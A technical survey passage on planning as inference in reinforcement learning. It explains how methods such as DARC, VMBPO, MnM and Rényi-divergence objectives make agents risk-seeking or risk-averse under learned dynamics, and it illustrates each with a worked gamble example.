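An agent can also estimate the bound from its own experience. The environment then generates next states with their real probabilities, and the agent doesn't need to know them because the transition terms have cancelled. Levine uses this to derive learning methods that have no dynamics model. The assumption that the model is accurate is therefore a problem mainly for planners, which average over predicted outcomes instead of observed ones.

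If one keeps p̂ in the distribution being approximated and p in the approximation, the terms no longer cancel, which leaves a penalty for model error that the next section covers. The standard derivation has no such penalty. Leibfried, for instance, treats learning the dynamics and finding the policy as separate inference problems.

### Other families bring the optimism back

Variational inference protects against optimism only if the variational family keeps the transitions fixed. A common choice is a *mean-field* family, which simplifies the computation by treating some unknowns as independent of each other.

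*What Information Buys in Active Inference* compares structured and mean-field families for an agent that is also learning its dynamics. (Active inference is a theory, with roots in neuroscience, in which agents seek both preferred outcomes and information.) The agent has beliefs about both the transition probabilities and the coming sequence of states. With a structured family, the planner keeps the model's predictive dynamics, which average the transition probabilities over the agent's belief about them. With a mean-field family, the planner treats the two beliefs as independent. This replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean and tilts the dynamics toward next states with high values.

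Suppose an agent thinks the risky action's success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.2, so a planner with the structured family values the gamble at −8 and almost always plays safe. The geometric means are √(0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.17 for success and √(0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79 for failure, which are slightly pessimistic on their own. But the mean-field planner multiplies them by the exponentials of the outcomes' values, 1 and exp(−10), and so treats success as almost certain. If its belief about the odds doesn't change, it takes the risk about 56% of the time.

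A cruder mean-field family treats actions as independent of the states that follow them. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) calls this a severe approximation, because the agent can no longer tell what each of its actions would lead to. In the standard gamble, any mix of the two actions would give some probability to playing safe and winning the gamble, which is impossible, so the approximation has to put all its probability on one action. The best bound is log 0.200 ≈ −1.61 for the risky action and −2 for the safe one, so the best approximation always gambles, whereas exact inference gambled only 60% of the time.

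### Planning as its own kind of inference

Researchers have used the name "planning as inference" for several kinds of inference. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them in one framework to show which corresponds to planning. Each kind maximizes the sum of an entropy term and a term that scores sequences by their probability and reward. Only the entropy term differs between them.

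| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| MAP (maximum a posteriori) | The single most probable sequence of states and actions | None |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed list of actions, averaging over states | The planning term, less the dependence of actions on states |
| Planning | The best policy | The randomness of states, given the previous state and action |
| Marginal | The total over all sequences | The planning term, plus the randomness of actions |

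The exact inference of the last section is marginal inference, which differs from planning because it also counts the randomness of actions. Marginal MAP has a different weakness. It chooses a fixed list of actions in advance, so the agent can't react to what happens. Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and then has to name the side, with a reward of 0 for the right answer and −10 for the wrong one. The best policy is to name the side the agent saw, which always earns 0, while the best fixed list of actions names the same side however the coin lands and averages −5.

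If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows its starting state, it has nothing to react to, so MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference have the same best value. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the usual methods are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

Choosing the right type of inference doesn't by itself stop the agent from seeking risk. Planning inference looks for the highest entropic value that any policy can achieve, with a parameter λ that plays the role of η here, so at λ = 1 it always takes the risk in the standard gamble. The same objective can be written as the expected return under q minus a penalty of 1/λ for each unit of KL divergence between q and p. The agent therefore plans as if the risky action succeeds with probability 0.9998 at λ = 1, 0.40 at λ = 0.1 and 0.22 at λ = 0.01. As λ approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit and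 q approaches p, so planning inference maximizes the ordinary expected return. Adding an entropy bonus for the policy in this limit gives exactly Levine's structured inference, so fixing the dynamics is equivalent to making the penalty infinite.

Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, extend the framework to active inference, which needs another entropy term for seeking information. They note that the computation grows with the square of the number of states, which limits the method in practice. They consider it misleading to measure the computation by the number of variables, as Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues do.

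### Tests at different levels of chance

To compare the types of inference, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 random tasks, each with a state made up of several variables. They controlled how random the transitions were, from deterministic to completely random. The tasks were small enough to compute the exact answer for every type of inference. For larger tasks, where that is impossible, they developed an approximate method called *value belief propagation*, which passes messages between the variables until the messages stop changing.

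In tasks with a lot of randomness, this method estimated the best achievable value more accurately than even the exact versions of the other types, and it chose better next actions. In tasks with little randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because they are then nearly equivalent to planning and have no approximation error.

Another test measured how much an agent loses by being unable to react. The agent could change how much the task required it to react, but reducing this requirement incurred a penalty. Value belief propagation left the task unchanged and earned 1. A planner based on marginal MAP simplified the task despite the penalty and earned 0.33, even though it could replan after every step.

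They also used six kinds of task from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems of each kind. Value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods on the four kinds that were almost deterministic. The other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin (a task about keeping a computer network running), scored 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale of randomness from 0 to 1. On these two, value belief propagation clearly outperformed the strongest marginal MAP planner. None of the competition tasks was as random as the synthetic ones where its advantage was greatest.

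The synthetic tasks can't show whether a planner takes too many risks. Their only reward was all-or-nothing and came at the end, so the return had just two possible values. With two values, every positive λ ranks policies by their probability of success, and a risk-seeking planner would make the same choices as a risk-neutral one. The standard gamble separates them because it has three possible returns. The planners in these experiments also received the correct transition probabilities, so the experiments measured the effect of chance with an accurate model and did not test the effect of model error.

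## Letting the planning dynamics differ from the real ones

If a planner keeps the real dynamics p in the success-conditioned distribution but uses different dynamics q in its approximation, the transition terms no longer cancel. They add a correction to the reward that lowers the score of plans that rely on transitions that are unlikely under p. Whether the agent becomes more careful or more reckless depends on whether it can adjust q.

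### An extra term in the reward

Suppose the policy is the same on both sides, so only the transitions differ. An average under p equals an average under q if the planner multiplies each sequence by the ratio of its two probabilities:

log E_p[exp(Σ r)] = log E_q[exp(Σ r) × Π p(s'|s,a)/q(s'|s,a)]

The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

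log E_p[exp(Σ r)] ≥ E_q[Σ r + Σ log (p(s'|s,a)/q(s'|s,a))]

The right side is an ordinary planning problem in q, except that each transition has log p/q added to its reward. A transition that is twice as likely under q as under p loses log 2, or about 0.69, and one that is half as likely gains the same amount. The average of these corrections over the outcomes q predicts is −KL(q‖p), the same penalty for assumed luck as in exact inference. Swapping p and q would also give a penalty, but computing it would require averaging over real outcomes, which the planner can't simulate.

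In the standard gamble, suppose the learned model gives the risky action a success probability of 0.9 and the planner uses that as q. A win is 4.5 times as likely in the model as in reality, so its reward falls by log 4.5, or 1.504. A loss is one-eighth as likely, so its reward rises by log 8, or 2.079. The average correction is again −1.15, which brings the gamble's score to −2.15, just below the safe action's −2, so an agent that picks the higher score takes the safe action.

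However, the correction only raises the predicted success probability above which the agent gambles from 0.8 to about 0.92. After one lucky try, a model that copies observed frequencies predicts success with probability 1, so the agent still gambles, despite a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61. The penalty is finite, unlike the KL(p‖p̂) for such a model in the first section, because it uses KL(p̂‖p), which averages over the outcomes the model predicts and so omits losses to which the model gives zero probability.

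The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the risky action scores −10 − 1.15 = −11.15 and the safe one −20, so the agent chooses the risky action again. The penalty also further lowers the value of actions that the model already undervalues. If an action succeeds 95% of the time but the model predicts 50%, its predicted value is −5 when it should be −0.5, and the penalty lowers it to −5.83.

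### Estimating the penalty with classifiers

The agent needs a correction only when it doesn't know p, because otherwise it could plan with p directly. Without knowing p, it can still estimate log p/q by comparing some real transitions with simulated ones. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) does this for an agent that practices in a *source* domain, such as a simulator, and has to perform in a *target* domain with different dynamics. Here q is the source domain's dynamics, which the agent can't change.

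Their method, DARC, trains two classifiers to guess whether a transition came from the target or the source. One sees the state, the action and the next state, while the other sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

log p/q = log [P(target|s,a,s')/P(source|s,a,s')] − log [P(target|s,a)/P(source|s,a)]

Suppose the agent has taken the risky action 1,000 times in a simulator, winning 900 times, and 100 times in the real gamble, winning 20 times. Given a win, the odds that it came from the real gamble are 20 to 900. Given only that the agent took the risky action, the odds are 100 to 1,000. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 0.22, whose logarithm is −1.50, the same correction as before. For a loss, the odds are 80 to 100, and dividing by 100 to 1,000 gives 8, whose logarithm is 2.08.

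The second classifier corrects for having much less real data. Without it, the average correction would be −3.45 instead of −1.15, and the risky action would lose points just because the agent had rarely tried it in reality. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests on a simulated robot arm, DARC did considerably worse with only one classifier. DARC also needed noise in the classifiers' inputs to keep them from overfitting to the few target transitions.

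The full method collects ten source transitions for every target transition, updates the classifiers, adds the estimated correction to the source rewards, and trains a maximum entropy policy with the corrected rewards. Because of its entropy bonus, the policy can still gamble in the example above. At a temperature of 1, it would gamble 46% of the time, compared with 73% without the correction.

In one experiment, a policy learned to exploit a simulator. The robot arm had a joint that worked in the source but not in the target. For the first 100,000 steps, the researchers measured the correction, an estimate of log p/q, but left it out of the reward. The estimate fell steadily as the policy came to rely on the joint that was broken in the target. Once they added the correction to the reward, the estimate rose again, reaching about zero after roughly a million steps.

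They also tested two other robots with a broken joint in the target, and one that could run backward in the source but would hit an obstacle in the target. On three of these four tasks, DARC matched or beat reinforcement learning trained directly in the target, with five to ten times less target experience. Two methods that learned a dynamics model did well on the simpler robots but poorly on a four-legged one with 111 state variables.

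In another test, a humanoid received no task reward, and falling ended its episode in the target but not in the source. Because of this difference, the correction alone taught it to stay standing for nearly the whole episode.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is near-optimal in the target under two assumptions. Every transition that can happen in the target must also be possible in the source, and the best target policy must earn a similar reward in both. The DARC policy's return in the target is then at most 4R√(ε/2) below the best policy's, where R is the largest return, including the entropy bonus, and ε measures how far the source and target transitions diverge.

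This guarantee can be too weak to prevent a bad gamble. If a simulator puts the success probability at 0.99, both assumptions hold, since the safe action always returns −2. But the gamble's corrected score is −1.64, so the agent prefers it. With ε around 0.9 and returns of magnitude up to 10, the formula allows a shortfall of about 27, whereas choosing the wrong action loses only 6. The main caveat the researchers give is that the source needs enough randomness, which a designer can usually supply by adding noise or combining several simulators.

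### Later work on mismatched dynamics

Many recent methods have to learn from fixed datasets, with a lot of source data and very little target data. *MOBODY* (2025) uses a benchmark with 200 source transitions for each target transition. It learns the target dynamics from both datasets, rather than relying only on source transitions that resemble the target. It uses separate networks to encode each domain's actions, but a shared model of how states change.

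*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) keeps the pair of successive states in each source transition but changes the action and reward. The method infers which action would have produced the same change of state in the target domain, then estimates the reward for that action. It selects which of these corrections to apply using a model of the target dynamics.

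A different approach compares learned representations of the data. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed datasets, the divergence between the representations equals the KL divergence from source to target dynamics plus a constant. DARC's penalty uses the KL divergence in the same order. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also considers other faults in the source data. Replacing the rewards of 30% of source transitions with random numbers had little effect on its results.

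The classifier estimate is still used, though not always for training. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026) trains a controller to decide how long buses should wait at stops. It computes the two-classifier ratio only as a diagnostic, and all five final training runs gave simulated transitions the same weight. The ratio compares the simulator with logged data, whose dynamics may differ from those of the environment used for the final evaluation.

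### Training the model and the policy on one objective

DARC takes q as given, but an agent with a learned model can also change q. Usually it trains the model to predict accurately and the policy to earn reward. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues called the resulting problem *objective mismatch*. According to Rawat, they found that the correlation between a model's likelihood and the reward it led to was as low as 0.07 on Half-Cheetah. They could also halve the return by altering a model without changing its likelihood.

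The mismatch may do little harm on a single task, because the model can specialize in the states that the policy visits. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as critical when the environment changes, because the agent then needs accurate predictions for a new set of states.

Several methods train the model according to how it will be used. *Value-aware* learning penalizes errors according to how much they affect predicted values, and *gradient-aware* learning gives more weight to states and actions where the policy's gradient is large. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) observes that such methods mostly assume deterministic dynamics and produce a single best model. Its method keeps probabilistic predictions but replaces the likelihood with losses suited to predicting many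 steps ahead. Rawat notes that value-based training also has a weakness, since a 2025 analysis found that MuZero's representations were systematically miscalibrated when the data changed.

Another solution is to use the bound with log p/q, a single score that an agent can raise by adjusting either the model or the policy. In the standard gamble, however, adjusting q removes the penalty's protection. The best q is the posterior dynamics, which brings the score from −2.15 back to −1.61, its value under exact inference, so the agent gambles again.

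### VMBPO

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (VMBPO; Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) optimizes the model and policy together in this way, using expectation maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The E-step keeps a baseline policy π fixed and finds the best planning dynamics q and a new policy. The M-step uses the result to update the baseline.

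The best q is again the posterior dynamics, and the new policy is proportional to π(a|s) × exp Q(s,a). Here Q comes from the optimistic backup of exact inference, with rewards multiplied by a temperature parameter η. The E-step estimates these quantities in four stages:

1. It fits q to real transitions, but weights each by exp(ηr + V(s') − Q(s,a)). If ten tries of the standard gamble produce two wins, each win has a weight of about 5 and each loss about 0.0002, so the model learns a success probability of 0.9998.
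2. It estimates log q/p with another network, ν. Training raises the average of ν on the model's transitions and lowers the average of exp ν on real ones, and the best solution is ν = log q/p.
3. It updates Q towards ηr + E_q[V(s') − ν], using only simulated transitions. For the gamble at η = 1, this gives −1.61.
4. It moves the new policy towards π × exp Q.

The M-step can copy the new policy into the baseline, as Chow and colleagues did in their experiments, or limit how far the baseline moves. Repeating the two steps strengthens the preference for gambling, because each round multiplies the odds of the risky action by exp(−1.61)/exp(−2), or about 1.48. The table assumes exact calculations, η = 1 and a baseline that starts with a 50% chance of each action.

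| Rounds | Risk taken, q optimized | Average return | Risk taken, q held at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −5 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | −5.58 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 88% | −7.26 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 98% | −7.88 | almost 0 |

The last column corresponds to maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), a 2018 method that Chow and colleagues compare with their own. MPO uses a similar alternation but sets the dynamics in q equal to the real ones. It therefore needs real transitions, whereas VMBPO can use simulated ones for much of its training. The learned dynamics that make VMBPO risk-seeking thus also reduce the amount of real data it needs.

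Chow and colleagues compared VMBPO with five other methods on six simulated control tasks. The five included MPO and model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which fits a model by maximum likelihood and trains a policy on short simulated sequences. With each method's best settings, VMBPO's final return was 22% higher than MBPO's on Hopper, a one-legged robot. On the Walker2D and Half-Cheetah robots, it was less than 1% higher, with standard deviations of roughly 800 to 1,300, and another method had a higher return than VMBPO on Half-Cheetah. These tasks involve too little randomness to show much about risk-seeking.

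A variant that computed q only at the end of the E-step was less stable because it had to estimate averages of exponentials from samples, and a few large values can dominate these averages. In the main version, more simulated data generally sped up learning but could slow it down early on, while the model was still inaccurate.

### A lower bound on average payoff

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More* (MnM), also train the model and policy on one objective, but change the quantity that it bounds. VMBPO maximizes the entropic value with a positive η, which is never below the average return. MnM requires positive rewards and treats the return itself, instead of its exponential, as proportional to the probability of success. For a single step with payoff R, the bound becomes

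log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log p/q]

The left side is the logarithm of the average payoff. The logarithm increases with the average, so maximizing the left side is the same as maximizing the average.

Adding 11 to each payoff of the standard gamble makes them all positive without changing which action is better. The safe action now pays 9, a win pays 11 and a loss pays 1, so the risky action averages 3. Its score depends on q as follows:

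| Success probability in q | Average log payoff | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (accurate) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 0.73 (best) | 1.76 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

The best q is proportional to p × R, which is 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 for a win and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a loss. The success probability under q is therefore 2.2/3, or about 0.73, and the gamble scores log 3, the logarithm of its average payoff. No other q gives the gamble a higher score. The safe action scores log 9, so the agent plays safe even though its planning dynamics are far too optimistic, and it would still play safe if they made success certain.

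The optimism of the best q depends on the constant that the designer adds. With a constant of 110 instead of 11, the best success probability is only 0.22, while with 10.01 it is 0.996. In each case, the gamble's best score equals the logarithm of its average payoff, so the ranking stays correct.

A lower bound can still cause the opposite mistake, where the agent rejects a gamble with a higher average payoff. Suppose the alternative to the gamble is a sure payoff of 2, which scores log 2, or 0.69. An agent whose q stays at 0.2 scores the gamble at only 0.48, so it takes the 2 even though the gamble averages 3. With an accurate model, this agent is risk-averse because it maximizes the average logarithm of the payoff.

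### The bound over many steps

For longer tasks, MnM adds up discounted rewards in the model, after replacing each reward r with

(1 − γ) log r + log p/q − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The proof treats γ as the probability of continuing after each step, which turns the discounted return into an average over random stopping times. It then applies Jensen's inequality twice, first to the stopping times and then to the sequences of states and actions. The first application can leave a gap even if the dynamics are deterministic and the model is perfect.

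The bound can rank policies differently from their expected returns. Suppose γ is 0.5 and one policy earns 9 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted return of 10. Another earns 4 at every step, for a discounted return of 8. The bound is log 6 for the first policy and log 8 for the second, so an agent that maximizes it chooses the worse policy. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their main bound may not be tight, and give a second version that also learns the distribution of stopping times. With the best choices of q and this distribution, the second version equals the logarithm of the expected return, and the best q is proportional to p × return for each whole sequence.

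The predictions of such a q may depend on the past as well as on the present state and action, because the amount of luck built into a step can depend on the rewards that the agent has already collected. The researchers had no algorithm for maximizing the tight version.

The practical algorithm, MnM, uses the simpler bound. It trains the policy on simulated transitions with the modified reward, then updates the model and a classifier, and occasionally collects new real data. As in a generative adversarial network, the classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from generated ones, while the model learns to generate transitions that pass as real. MnM also trains the model to favor next states with high values.

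One classifier is enough here because each comparison pairs a real next state with a simulated one from the same state and action. If C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, log[C/(1 − C)] estimates log(p/q).

The guarantee requires an optimal classifier. If the classifier instead can't distinguish wins from losses in the gamble and always outputs 0.5, the penalty disappears and the best q sets the success probability to 1. The risky action then scores log 11, or 2.40, which is higher than the safe action's 2.20, so the agent gambles.

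### Experiments in small worlds

Eysenbach and colleagues compared MnM with VMBPO in a three-state world where going right gave slightly more reward than going left, but wind blew the agent out of the right-hand state half the time, so going left was better on average. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO took the riskier option of going right and received less reward. This is direct evidence of the difference between the two objectives, though only in one very simple world.

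The researchers then tested MnM on a grid with 100 squares, where the environment replaced half the agent's chosen moves with random ones. MnM learned to reach the goal faster than both VMBPO and Q-learning, a standard method that here used the correct dynamics. In MnM's model, the random moves tended to lead towards the goal, which may have made exploration easier. The researchers calculated this model from the real dynamics and the learned values, so the test didn't include errors from fitting a model to data. Tests that removed parts of the modified reward showed that the logarithm was crucial, but removing the penalty had little effect and may have helped slightly.

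In a related grid, they compared each objective with the true return. MnM's objective stayed below the logarithm of the true return, as the theorem predicts, while VMBPO's overestimated performance. They also reused the optimistic dynamics for three new goals. On two, learning with the optimistic dynamics was about as fast as with the real ones. On the third and hardest, Q-learning succeeded only with the optimistic dynamics.

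The penalty mattered more when the model was too coarse to represent the environment. In a grid with 225 squares, the model had to make the same predictions for every square in a 3 × 3 block. Near a wall, it averaged blocked and open squares, so it predicted some chance of walking through the wall. The agent tried to do so and failed when it planned without the penalty, but adding the penalty made it keep away from the walls and reach the goal.

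This test also used an idealized classifier, which the researchers computed from the true and learned dynamics. The real probability of passing through a wall is zero, which made log p/q minus infinity for those transitions, so they had to smooth the classifier's output to make the optimization work.

### Robot benchmarks without the penalty

For the simulated robots, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the penalty and the logarithm from the policy's objective. They had found that the penalty hurt performance, probably because it discouraged the agent from exploring places where its model was wrong. The policy instead maximized the predicted reward in the learned model, as in MBPO. They still used the classifier and the value of the next state, but only to train the model.

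This version performed about as well as MBPO on three running and hopping tasks and better than VMBPO. It beat MBPO on all four tasks with a robotic claw, and it beat a standard model-free method on two of them. On one claw task, it also outperformed value-aware learning and a method that weighted the training data by value. These results support the new way of training the model, but they don't test the lower bound, which no longer applies.

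Dropping the penalty removes the protection against optimistic predictions. In the shifted gamble, an agent that used the best q of 0.73 with the plain payoffs would value the risky action at 8.33 instead of 3, so it would still choose a sure 9 but turn down a sure 8.

The robots' environments were deterministic, so in theory the best model would match them exactly. But the learned model on a pushing task predicted that the puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, which can make a deterministic environment look random and so allow optimistic predictions. All their main robot tests simulated only one step at a time, and longer simulations worsened performance on the task where they tried them.

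### Recent uses of deliberate optimism

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) also biases a model towards high rewards to encourage exploration, but gives the bias a weight that changes over time. In small tasks, the agent provably converges on an optimal policy if the weight shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. The optimism thus fades as data accumulates, whereas MnM's best q for the shifted gamble stays at 0.73 however much data the agent has. The best schedule for the weight in practice is still unknown, and convergence is unproven for the version with neural networks.

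*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also applies the bound on the logarithm of a positive reward to language models. It uses the bound to train a model on its own reasoning, with more weight on sequences that earn a higher reward. In text generation, the model chooses each piece of text and the next state is just the text so far, so favoring successful sequences doesn't require any assumption about luck in the environment.

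Other planners avoid optimistic dynamics. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) lets only the policy vary, so the transition terms cancel as in Levine's derivation. *VariBASed* (2026), which plans under uncertainty about the task, warns that fitting every part of the model by expectation maximization would make the agent's beliefs and the learned transitions and rewards optimistic. It therefore builds its inference around an improved policy.

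## Setting the attitude to risk in the inference objective

VMBPO is risk-seeking because its planning dynamics make favorable outcomes more likely than they really are. Levine's method holds the dynamics fixed and, apart from its entropy bonus, is risk-neutral. A designer might want an agent between these two, or one that avoids risk. In *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence*, Ito and Kashima let the designer set the attitude to risk with a single number in the inference objective.

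### Replacing the KL divergence

Levine's planner uses KL divergence to measure how close its trajectories q(τ) come to the success-conditioned distribution p(τ|O). Ito and Kashima also hold the transition probabilities fixed, but they use the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order. If positive η means risk-seeking, the order is 1 − η and the divergence is

D(q‖p) = −(1/η) log E_q[(q/p)^(−η)]

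As η approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence. Ito and Kashima work with costs, so their η has the opposite sign, and their η = −1 corresponds to η = +1 here.

The transition probabilities again cancel from the ratio of q(τ) to p(τ|O). But the planner now averages an exponential of the reward over chance outcomes, where Levine's averages the reward itself. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing

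(1/η) log E_p[exp(η × (Σ r − Σ log π(a|s)))]

This is the entropic value of the return plus a bonus for choosing improbable actions. Near η = 0 it is Levine's objective, the expected return plus the policy's entropy. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/η) log E_p[exp(ηV(s'))]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions

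Setting η = 1 in the first line gives the backup of exact inference. The table shows what happens in the standard gamble with an accurate model.

| η | Value of the risky action | How often this policy takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact inference) | −1.61 | 60% |
| 0.80 | −2.01 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −3.17 | 24% |
| 0.1 | −7.05 | 0.6% |
| near 0 (fixed dynamics) | −8 | 0.25% |
| −0.1 | −8.65 | 0.13% |
| −1 | −9.78 | 0.04% |

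An agent that always picks the action with the higher value starts to gamble at an η of about 0.80.

As η approaches 1 from below, the best policy approaches that of exact inference. This is only a limit, because at η = 1 itself the objective is log(0.135 + 0.200) ≈ −1.09 for every policy that gives both actions some probability, so it can't be used to choose among them.

As with exact inference, the agent's choice depends on the units of reward. At η = 0.1, multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the agent prefer to gamble, unless the designer also divides η by ten.

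If the dynamics are deterministic, η doesn't change the best policy. Ito and Kashima point out that this isn't obvious, because the policy still chooses its actions at random, and a risk-averse agent might be expected to penalize that randomness too. The bonus for improbable actions exactly offsets this penalty.

Exact inference has a computational advantage. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi et al., 2025) puts separate weights on two penalties, one for departing from a baseline policy and one for departing from the real transition probabilities. When the weights are equal, as in exact inference, the exponential of the value satisfies a linear equation. The agent can then estimate the value by simulating episodes under the baseline policy and averaging exp(return), without working backward from the last step. But the weight on the policy penalty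 has to be positive, so the two weights can be equal only for a risk-seeking agent, and a designer who wants risk aversion in a random environment can't use this method.

Bhole and colleagues also consider using each solution as the baseline policy for the next round. In the standard gamble, each round multiplies the odds of the risky action by the exponential of the difference between its value and the safe action's. At η = 0.5 this factor is 0.31, so the agent eventually stops gambling. At η = 1 it is 1.48, the same as in VMBPO, and the agent eventually gambles every time.

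### The same link in continuous time

In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (September 2026), Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki proved a similar result for systems that change continuously under random disturbances. They weight each path that the system could follow without control by exp(−cost/λ), where the cost depends only on the states along the path. Finding the controlled system with the smallest Rényi divergence, of order 1 − λη, from this weighted distribution of paths is equivalent to solving a standard risk-sensitive control problem.

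The result requires control and noise to act on the system in the same directions. A boat whose engine only pushes it forward, in a wind that also pushes it sideways, doesn't meet this condition. The control cost must also be quadratic and give more weight to directions with less noise. If the noise and the control cost are fixed, λ has to change with η, so a designer can't change the agent's attitude to risk without also changing the target distribution. The two problems also have different solutions, since the best control input for the risk-sensitive problem is the one from the inference problem multiplied by the order of the divergence.

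The paper is purely theoretical, and Kataoka and colleagues leave methods for solving the inference problem to future work.

### Planning against an opponent

An agent that uses exact inference plans as if it could buy good luck. A risk-averse agent plans as if an opponent could buy bad luck for it. Game theorists usually call this imaginary opponent "nature". For negative η, the identity that Bhole and colleagues use is

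(1/η) log E_p[exp(ηV)] = min over q of { E_q[V] + KL(q‖p)/|η| }

The transition probabilities q minimize the agent's score plus a term that grows as q departs from p. When |η| is large, this term has little weight, and q makes bad outcomes much more likely than they are under p. As η approaches 0, the term's weight grows and q returns to p.

The proof follows the same steps as for the optimistic version. Nature's best choice is proportional to p(s') × exp(ηV(s')), which makes low-value outcomes more probable.

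In the standard gamble at η = −1, nature lowers the chance of winning from 0.2 to about 0.00001. The average return is then almost exactly −10, and the penalty for this change adds 0.22, which gives the −9.78 in the table. The penalty is small because losing was already likely. In *Tractable Optimism*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues call this version of nature "demonic" and the version that helps a risk-seeking agent "angelic".

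### Why this helps with a wrong model

Suppose the agent plans with a learned model p̂, so nature starts from p̂ instead of p. One of the distributions that nature could choose is the real one. Since nature picks the choice that gives the lowest score, the agent's score can't be higher than the score for q = p. Rearranging gives a guarantee about the real environment:

real average return ≥ risk-averse score in the model − KL(p‖p̂)/|η|

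In a task with several steps, the guarantee sums the divergence over the states that the new policy visits in the real environment, and the model may be much less accurate in those states than on its training data.

For the standard gamble with p̂ = 0.9, KL(p‖p̂) is 1.36. At η = −1 the agent values the risky action at −7.70, which guarantees a real average return of at least −9.06. The real average is −8. The agent values the safe action at −2, so it correctly chooses the safe action. At η = −0.1 the guarantee is −15.2, which is useless because the worst possible return is −10. The agent now values the risky action at −1.59, which is better than −2, so it gambles.

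| η | Value of the risky action when p̂ = 0.9 | Success probability in the model at which the agent starts to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | −0.65 | 0.71 |
| near 0 | −1 | 0.80 |
| −0.1 | −1.59 | 0.87 |
| −0.5 | −5.51 | 0.988 |
| −1 | −7.70 | 0.9997 |

At η = −1, a single recorded failure in 3,000 tries is enough to make the agent choose the safe action. But if the agent has tried the risky action only once and it happens to succeed, the learned probability of success is 1. Adding any chance of failure would then carry an infinite penalty, so the agent values the risky action at 0, however risk-averse it is.

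For the same reason, risk aversion does not protect a planner whose model predicts a single next state for each action, however wrong the model is.

Strong risk aversion also makes the agent reject good gambles. Suppose an action succeeds 95% of the time and the model predicts this correctly. The action averages −0.5, but at η = −1 the agent values it at −7.0 and takes the sure −2 instead. The formula penalizes a predicted chance of failure in the same way whether the prediction is well established or a guess.

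An entropy bonus can't replace risk aversion. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures risk by the average return over the worst fraction of episodes. It proves that, for any positive temperature, there are tasks where adding an entropy bonus lowers this average by any chosen amount. The bonus rewards variety without favoring courses of action whose returns vary less.

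### A budget instead of a price

In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a more direct way to plan with unreliable transition probabilities. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a version in which each state-action pair has its own set, containing every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the model's. The worst case can be any distribution in the set, with no penalty for differing from the model.

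Suppose the budget is 0.05. If p̂ = 0.9, the lowest success probability within the budget is about 0.79, which makes the risky action worth −2.07, so the agent plays safe. If p̂ = 0.95, the lowest is about 0.87, which makes the action worth −1.32, so the agent gambles, whether the real probability is 0.95 or 0.2. A budget large enough to include the real dynamics guarantees that the agent's return will be at least its worst-case estimate. If the real probability is 0.2, this takes a budget of 1.36 for p̂ = 0.9, and no finite budget is enough for p̂ = 1.

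Unlike a penalty weight on deviations from the learned dynamics, a limit on their size doesn't depend on the units of reward. With a limit, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every worst-case return by ten, so the agent's choice doesn't change.

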